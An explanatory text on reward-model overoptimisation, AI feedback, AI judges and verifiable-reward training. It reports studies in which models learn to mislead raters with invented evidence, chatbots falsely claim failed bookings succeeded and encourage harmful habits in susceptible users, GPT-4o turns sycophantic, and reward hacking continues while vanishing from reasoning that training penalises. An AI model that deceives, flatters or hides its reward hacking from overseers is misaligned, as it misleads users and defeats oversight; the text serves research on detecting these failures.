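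Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation of the reward model only when they stopped collecting labels. In online training, once the agent uses a loophole often, raters see it in the clips, and their labels lower the predicted reward for that behaviour. The agent's own exploration therefore exposes errors in the reward model that raters can correct. The correction takes time, and performance sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy.

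Gao and colleagues use their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate how much repeated updates help. If developers divide the same total distance d into k rounds and retrain the reward model before each one, the true reward rises by

β × d × ln k

With β = 0.1 and d = 10, two rounds add 0.7 points, four add 1.4 and eight add 2.1, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds 0.7 points. The formula must break down once rounds become very short. It also assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that fresh feedback slows overoptimisation but that the benefit shrinks with each round.

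Online labels can also trap an agent in unproductive behaviour. When contractors did the labelling instead of the program in the Atari experiments, the agents did clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pong*. The contractors preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. They probably meant to encourage exploration, but the reward model learnt to reward these moves for their own sake, and the agent repeated them without making progress.

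### When the raters are fooled

A reward model's error has two parts. One is the difference between its score and what raters would say, and the other is the difference between what raters say and what is true. New labels reduce only the first. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out the second, which they illustrate with a robot hand that learnt from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

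Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the second part with real people. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on general chatbot comparisons and another trained on human judgements of similar answers. They had noticed that people usually judge code by running a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests.

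Forty-five people then judged the models' output without knowing whether it came from before or after RLHF. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong output that people approved | Judgements that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
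| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' correctness barely changed after RLHF. The people judging programs spent slightly longer on each one and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on true correctness, the models improved and misled people far less often, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain the result.

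When answering questions, the trained models gave more convincing invented evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, so people relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the person wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the first test the person wrote.

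More labels from the same people would not have solved this. A reward model that predicted their judgements perfectly would still predict a 70% chance that they approve a wrong answer from the first model in the table. With the specific reward model, people were wrong more often than right, so majority votes would probably have made the labels worse. Wen and colleagues also warn that developers who read a few examples can be fooled in the same way.

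A developer can measure the problem by tracking how often raters approve wrong answers, which can be identified with answer keys or by experts with no time limit. Testing raters on about 70 wrong answers from each version of the policy would detect a rise from 47% to 70% four times out of five. If this rate is rising, the developer should spend the budget on longer time limits or better-qualified raters before buying more labels.

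### Learning to please users

Collecting ratings from users costs a developer almost nothing, but users have even less reason than paid raters to check an answer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learnt to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of travelling.

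In another setting, simulated users asked for support with harmful habits. Some rewarded encouragement, and the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learnt to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the others sound advice. The original model had almost never behaved this way. Although the training method explored only through random sampling, the behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

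Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither worked well. Mixing in data from standard safety training did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. When they had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but learnt to steer users away from booking. The simulated users were deliberately easy to exploit, so the experiments show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it would happen with real users. Paid raters are harder to target individually, because the model usually knows nothing about who will judge its answer.

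#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder form of this problem reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning its responses were aimed too much at pleasing users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

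OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report a test of the thumbs data alone, so how much that data contributed is unknown. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

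The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of signal. The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user data and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and block releases over behavioural problems even when the metrics are good.

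This case differs from the Atari loopholes because more thumbs-up data would have confirmed that users liked the answers without exposing the problem.

#### Habits that spread

A reward can also produce habits well outside the situations it applies to. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. Answers in the optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions, a rate per answer nearly 80 times that of other answers.

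OpenAI compared training answers that used creature words, such as "goblin", with answers to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creature words higher. The habit of using these words also grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers without that personality. Model answers from reinforcement learning then entered the data for later training, which made the habit more likely to continue. OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and showed the habit too. Mentioning goblins does little harm, but an exaggerated tone of confidence could spread in the same way and be much harder to count.

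### Warning signs and responses

Four measurements can reveal many of these problems during training. Each also has a less worrying explanation that a developer should rule out.

| Sign | Other possible explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward rises but fresh human judgements do not | Too few comparisons to detect a small gain | Return to the best earlier version, label current answers and retrain the reward model |
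| Benchmark scores fall | The model is forgetting skills that the new training does not use | Mix in some of the original training data, or stop earlier |
| Answers get longer | Users want the extra detail | Have raters check the added text and compare answers of similar length |
| Reward heads disagree more about current answers than about labelled ones | The prompts have changed | Label those answers, and use cautious scores until the labels arrive |

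Rising predicted reward is a warning sign when people no longer prefer newer versions of the agent to older ones. Some gap between predicted and true reward is normal, because selection always favours answers that the reward model happens to overrate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing the reward model with human judgements it never trained on, adversarial prompts and calibration checks. For example, if the model predicts that raters will prefer certain current answers 90% of the time but they do so only 70% of the time, its scores for those answers are overconfident. High accuracy on old comparisons is not enough, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) cites several studies that distinguish this accuracy from the quality of the policy a reward model produces.

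A stronger KL penalty may work no better than stopping training early. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, regardless of the penalty's strength. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

**Falling benchmarks.** InstructGPT lost some ability on public language tests during RLHF, and mixing in updates from its original training greatly reduced the loss. A model's general ability can drop even while it pleases its rater, as with the collapsed policies in the online DPO experiments. A falling score is stronger evidence of a problem than a steady score is of its absence. The manipulative chatbots of Williams and colleagues scored about the same as before on most tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and detecting their manipulation required testing them in conversations like those in training.

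Penalising long answers treats one symptom of poor feedback. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that correcting for length in DPO did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on length. A policy that can no longer gain reward by writing more may exploit another feature, such as confidence.

Suppose three reward heads give one answer scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and another answer 0.5, 2.5 and 4.0. The second has a higher average, 2.3 against 2.0, but a much lower minimum. A cautious developer trains the policy on the lowest score, which favours the first answer, and sends the second to raters. This lets the system explore uncertain answers without rewarding them before anyone has judged them. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles and cautious scores reduced overoptimisation, although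 one of these found that ensembles did not eliminate it. If the raters were fooled, the heads can agree and still be wrong.

OpenAI has described a more direct test of whether a model serves its grader or its user. Researchers train the model to believe that the grader prefers one kind of answer and the user or developer prefers the opposite, then see which preference it follows. Without this conflict, a model might follow the grader's preference because it assumes the user shares it.

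A warning sign can stop working if training penalises it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run in which the model's written reasoning affected its reward. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the reward, mentions of hacking were about as frequent at the end as at the beginning.

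Newer models may need such warnings less often. According to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Cheating is easier to detect than flattery, though, because somebody can usually check whether the work was done.

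## Using AI judges and automatic checks alongside people

A language model can compare thousands of pairs of answers in the time a rater needs to read one pair carefully, and a program can test code even faster. When labels cost almost nothing, an agent can explore far more widely, because it can get feedback on whatever it tries and no longer has to save its requests for the behaviour that matters most.

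When judging is free, the limits are the judge's errors and the variety of the agent's own attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly gives full marks to one answer in 1,000. An agent that writes 100 answers has about a 10% chance of producing such an answer, while one that writes 10,000 almost certainly will, and training then makes that answer more common. The judge also can't reward a good answer that the agent never writes.

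### AI labels in place of human ones

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps the RLHF loop but replaces the raters with a language model. Developers first write instructions for this judge, usually a description of the task, some principles and a few examples. For each pair of answers, the judge estimates how likely the first is to be better. Developers can swap the order and average the two estimates. If an answer gets 70% when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, its label is 57.5%.

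In constitution-based training, the instructions are a written list of general principles. Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022), which added a stage before the comparisons. In this stage, the model drafts an answer, criticises it under one of the principles and rewrites it, and developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. AI labels covered only harmlessness in that work, and people still judged helpfulness. Written principles let a developer change a sentence and relabel the whole dataset overnight.

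AI labels can come close to human ones on simple tasks. In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee and colleagues trained one model to summarise text using AI labels and another using human labels. People preferred the first model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, and the second model's 73% of the time. In a later test on conversations with an assistant, AI labels alone were useless.

### Sending only the hard items to people

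That test comes from Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, who used AI labels for most pairs and human labels for those the AI had probably got wrong. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. Developers train a reward model on these labels.
3. A program ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with their labels. Easy pairs, which GPT-4o mostly labelled correctly, end up near the top. Unusual and mislabelled pairs end up near the bottom.
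4. The program reverses the labels at the very bottom, which contradict the reward model most strongly, and sends the pairs just above them to people.
5. Developers train a new reward model on the human labels and the AI labels near the top, leaving out some doubtful pairs in between. They repeat each human label several times in the training data so that the far more numerous AI labels don't drown it out. The process then returns to the third step.

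After several rounds, the final reward model labels the whole dataset. Xu and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's assistant conversations and on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4o's labels matched the human ones 74.7% of the time on conversations and 78.8% on summaries. When people labelled only 6% of the conversation pairs and 7% of the summary pairs, the reward models reached 89.6% and 88.0% accuracy. Without any human labels, repeating the loop left accuracy at about 75%.

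They then trained models with DPO on each set of labels. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred these models' answers to the starting model's.

| Labels | Share from people | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 0% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, plus people on random pairs | 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, plus people on targeted pairs | 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 100% | 55.7% | 60.2% |

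Targeting made a large difference on conversations but had little room to help on summaries, where AI labels were already almost as good as human ones. Xu and colleagues think their method beat the fully human labels because it left out noisy labels.

The human feedback in this test came from existing labels that the program revealed on request. These labels may have been unusually clean. Anthropic's own reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices on such conversations only 67–74% of the time, so an accuracy near 90% is surprising. With noisier raters, 6% of the labels might not be enough.

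The method can also miss GPT-4o's systematic errors. If GPT-4o consistently prefers confident answers, the reward model learns to prefer them too. Because the two then agree, the mislabelled pairs rise to the top, where the only safeguard is a human check of a sample that makes up less than 0.1% of the data.

Hybrid preference routing trains a separate model to predict which pairs would improve the reward model most if a person labelled them instead of an AI.

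#### Ignorance and disagreement

An AI judge's total uncertainty is a poor guide to which items people should label because, as with reward models, only part of it comes from ignorance that labels reduce. The rest comes from real disagreement. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates the two by treating the judge's prediction as equivalent to a certain number of human labels.

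Suppose an AI judge's prediction counts as much as five human labels, and the judge expects people to split evenly on two items. Nobody has labelled the first item, while 40 people have labelled the second and split 20 to 20. Both estimates are 50%. One more label would move the first estimate to 58% and the second only to 51%, so a person should label the first item.

Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. When a tenth of the items were sent out for labels, choosing them by the judge's epistemic uncertainty (the part due to lack of knowledge) removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty. However, choosing the items with the fewest existing labels worked about as well, because the judge's epistemic uncertainty was about the same for all items.

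Asking the judge for its confidence worked badly. In a separate experiment, the judge had to predict the rolls of weighted dice from written descriptions. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, and 15 when the description made its predictions almost perfect.

### Critics that help a person find faults

An AI critic points out possible faults in an answer, and the rater checks each one before labelling the answer. This suits answers whose faults are hard to find but easy to confirm, such as a program that fails only on an empty list.

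*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes a model that OpenAI trained to critique code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs and described them, so the researchers knew which bugs the critic should find. People also compared critiques, and the critic learnt from their choices through RLHF. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it reported fewer of these than the critic did alone, and caught about as many real bugs.

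Wen and colleagues found that people with a few minutes per answer approved up to 70% of the wrong ones. A critic could help with this, but if it misses the same errors as the policy, raters may trust a wrong answer more because the critic flagged no fault. A developer can test for this by choosing answers with known faults that the critic misses, then comparing how often raters with and without the critic approve them.

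### Where AI judges fall short

AI judges do best when the instructions name a specific fault. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, six people judged whether answers contained a particular violation. An AI judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (88.9%).

Overall quality is harder to judge. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), groups of three experts compared research plans. The best AI judge, GPT-5-Thinking, agreed with the expert majority 75.3% of the time. A majority vote of three AI judges did worse, at 69.2%, so voting did not cancel out the weaker judges' errors. The judges were also stricter than the experts about whether a plan met each requirement. Excessive strictness slows learning by withholding reward from some good plans, but leniency is probably more dangerous because it rewards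 bad plans and makes them more common.

The largest gap between AI judges and people appeared on research proposals in AI safety. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten researchers scored proposals written by an AI model, discussed their scores in pairs and then revised the scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. With so few pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%.

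Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance here, although Baig and colleagues note that both were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

Baig and colleagues found two causes of the errors. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

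A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. More effort might therefore change both scores. The test measures agreement with researchers, who could be wrong about which project would succeed.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) used experimental results as the standard instead. Models and human experts designed experiments for eight AI research problems, and the same coding agent carried them out. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best experts' results with less than half the computation. Models can therefore be good at research when experiments correct them, yet poor at predicting which proposals experts will favour. Developers thus have reason to be cautious with AI judges where nothing else will reveal the judges' mistakes.

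### Rewards from tests and proof checkers

For some tasks, a program can replace the judge. A unit test runs a piece of code and checks its output, and a proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such checks as the reward, which avoids the cost of human labels and of a reward model. A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works like this:

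1. The policy makes several attempts at a problem, for example eight.
2. The checker gives each attempt 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward and usually rescales the result.
4. Training makes attempts with a positive result more likely and attempts with a negative result less likely.

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Before rescaling, each correct attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight fail, every attempt gets 0 and the policy learns nothing from them, no matter how accurate the checker is. The table shows the chance that a group contains at least one correct attempt.

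| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% | 10% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0008% | 0.006% | 0.1% |

More computation helps with problems the policy occasionally solves, but hardly at all with those it almost never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new ways of reasoning give no signal.

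#### Why attempts become alike

Training also tends to reduce the variety in the attempts. Researchers usually measure this variety with entropy, the average uncertainty about what the policy will do next. A robot that takes each of two routes half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. If it takes one route 90% of the time, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and at 99% it is 0.08 bits.

Entropy can fall even when the checker rewards every correct method equally. Suppose a policy solves a problem by algebra 30% of the time and by a diagram 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. It samples algebra three times as often as the diagram, so algebra gets three times as much reinforcement. The gap widens with each update, and the policy may eventually stop using the diagram, even though that method was also correct.

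*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) notes that studies of GRPO-style training consistently report a rapid fall in entropy. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) collects explanations for this fall, including the limits that training places on each update, the reuse of old attempts, and early overconfidence at a few important decision points.

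Lower entropy is not always bad. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) explains that entropy can fall because the policy has stopped making errors, stopped phrasing the same solution in different ways, or lost a correct method. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter model, performance did not consistently follow overall entropy. A developer learns more by counting the different correct methods in the policy's attempts.

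### Does the training find solutions the starting model could not?

Researchers usually address this question with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the starting model solves an easy problem 40% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time. After training, it solves the easy one 95% of the time and never solves the hard one. The average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 21% to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the starting model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only the easy one.

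Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in 2025. The trained models did better when given one attempt, but their starting models had overtaken them by 256 attempts. Many researchers concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) supports the finding and shows that the losses occur mainly on problems the starting model rarely solves, so correct attempts seldom appear in the small groups used for training. In a study with 3,000 prompts, the model stopped solving some of these problems after training with ordinary GRPO. A modified version preserved the rare solutions by reinforcing answers only on problems the starting model already solved often enough, and keeping the policy close to that model on the rest.

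There is also evidence that training expands what a model can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems during training. Some that the starting model had not solved in 256 attempts became solvable, but as training continued, the loss of other problems increasingly offset these gains. Overall pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model has learned to solve new problems. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the starting model's, while training on problems the model already solved more often could lower it.

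*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that practice on problems a model can solve helps with ones it practically can't, because practice makes each step more reliable. If a solution takes 30 steps and the model gets each step right 70% of the time, it succeeds about once in 44,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises that figure to 95%, it succeeds 21% of the time.

The measurements can be misleading. Starting models often write longer answers than trained ones, so a length limit cuts off more of their attempts. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) shows that such limits can create or hide a reversal in the models' ranking, and recommends comparing both models on the same prompts. A model may also be able to solve a problem that it failed in 256 attempts. If its chance of success is 1 in 1,000 per attempt, it will fail all 256 about 77% of the time.

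The evidence suggests that RLVR can make some practically unreachable solutions common, but it can also remove others. Which effect is larger depends on the problems chosen, the length of training and the starting model. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that in a simple setting, a poor starting model can get stuck on faulty reasoning that sometimes happens to give the right answer, because the checker rewards only the answer.

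### Keeping the attempts varied

Directly rewarding entropy is a crude remedy. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that it made entropy grow out of control and destabilized training. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a more selective method, which gives a bonus for final answers that have rarely appeared before. This applies the optimistic bonus for untried actions to results, so a model gains nothing by rewording a familiar answer.

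Outside help can lead a policy to attempts that its own random sampling would not produce. A curriculum that starts with easier problems can give the policy the skills to make its first correct attempts at harder ones. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026), another model writes the first steps of a solution and the policy completes it. The other model can be weaker than the policy because its purpose is to start the policy on paths it would not have taken by itself. If the completed solution passes the check, training makes the policy more likely to take that path again.

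### What still needs people

People still have to decide what the checks and judges should reward. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone has to make sure the statement means what they intended. Unit tests cover only the cases their author included. When patients disagree about how the robot should behave, the hospital has to choose, however good the AI judges are.

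The risk is greatest where AI systems do long tasks that nobody can easily check. Anthropic used AI agents to find training methods that reduce known failures in other models, and used benchmarks to test whether each method worked. The project's researchers consider this work comparatively safe to automate, and cite an argument that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgement would let their errors pass.

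People also have to audit the judges. An audit should include a random sample of items the judge was confident about, as well as those it flagged as uncertain. If the judge is wrong on 5% of its confident labels, a random sample of 59 of them has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. The sample should come from the current policy's answers, particularly the highest-scoring ones, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the judge overrates.

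*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that AI judges often seem to match or surpass people because researchers compare them with pooled human labels. Suppose three raters and an AI judge are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. Any two raters agree with each other 68% of the time, but the judge agrees with the raters' majority 74% of the time, because a majority makes fewer mistakes than one person. The judge looks better than the raters although it is equally accurate. A fair test compares both the judge and an additional rater with the same majority.

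The audit's labels also have to be reliable. In the study by Baig et al., researchers' preferences between proposals matched those of colleagues outside their discussion 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards, so discussion alone did not help. Among judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. An auditor can keep only these confident judgements, but then the AI judge is not tested on the items that people found hard.
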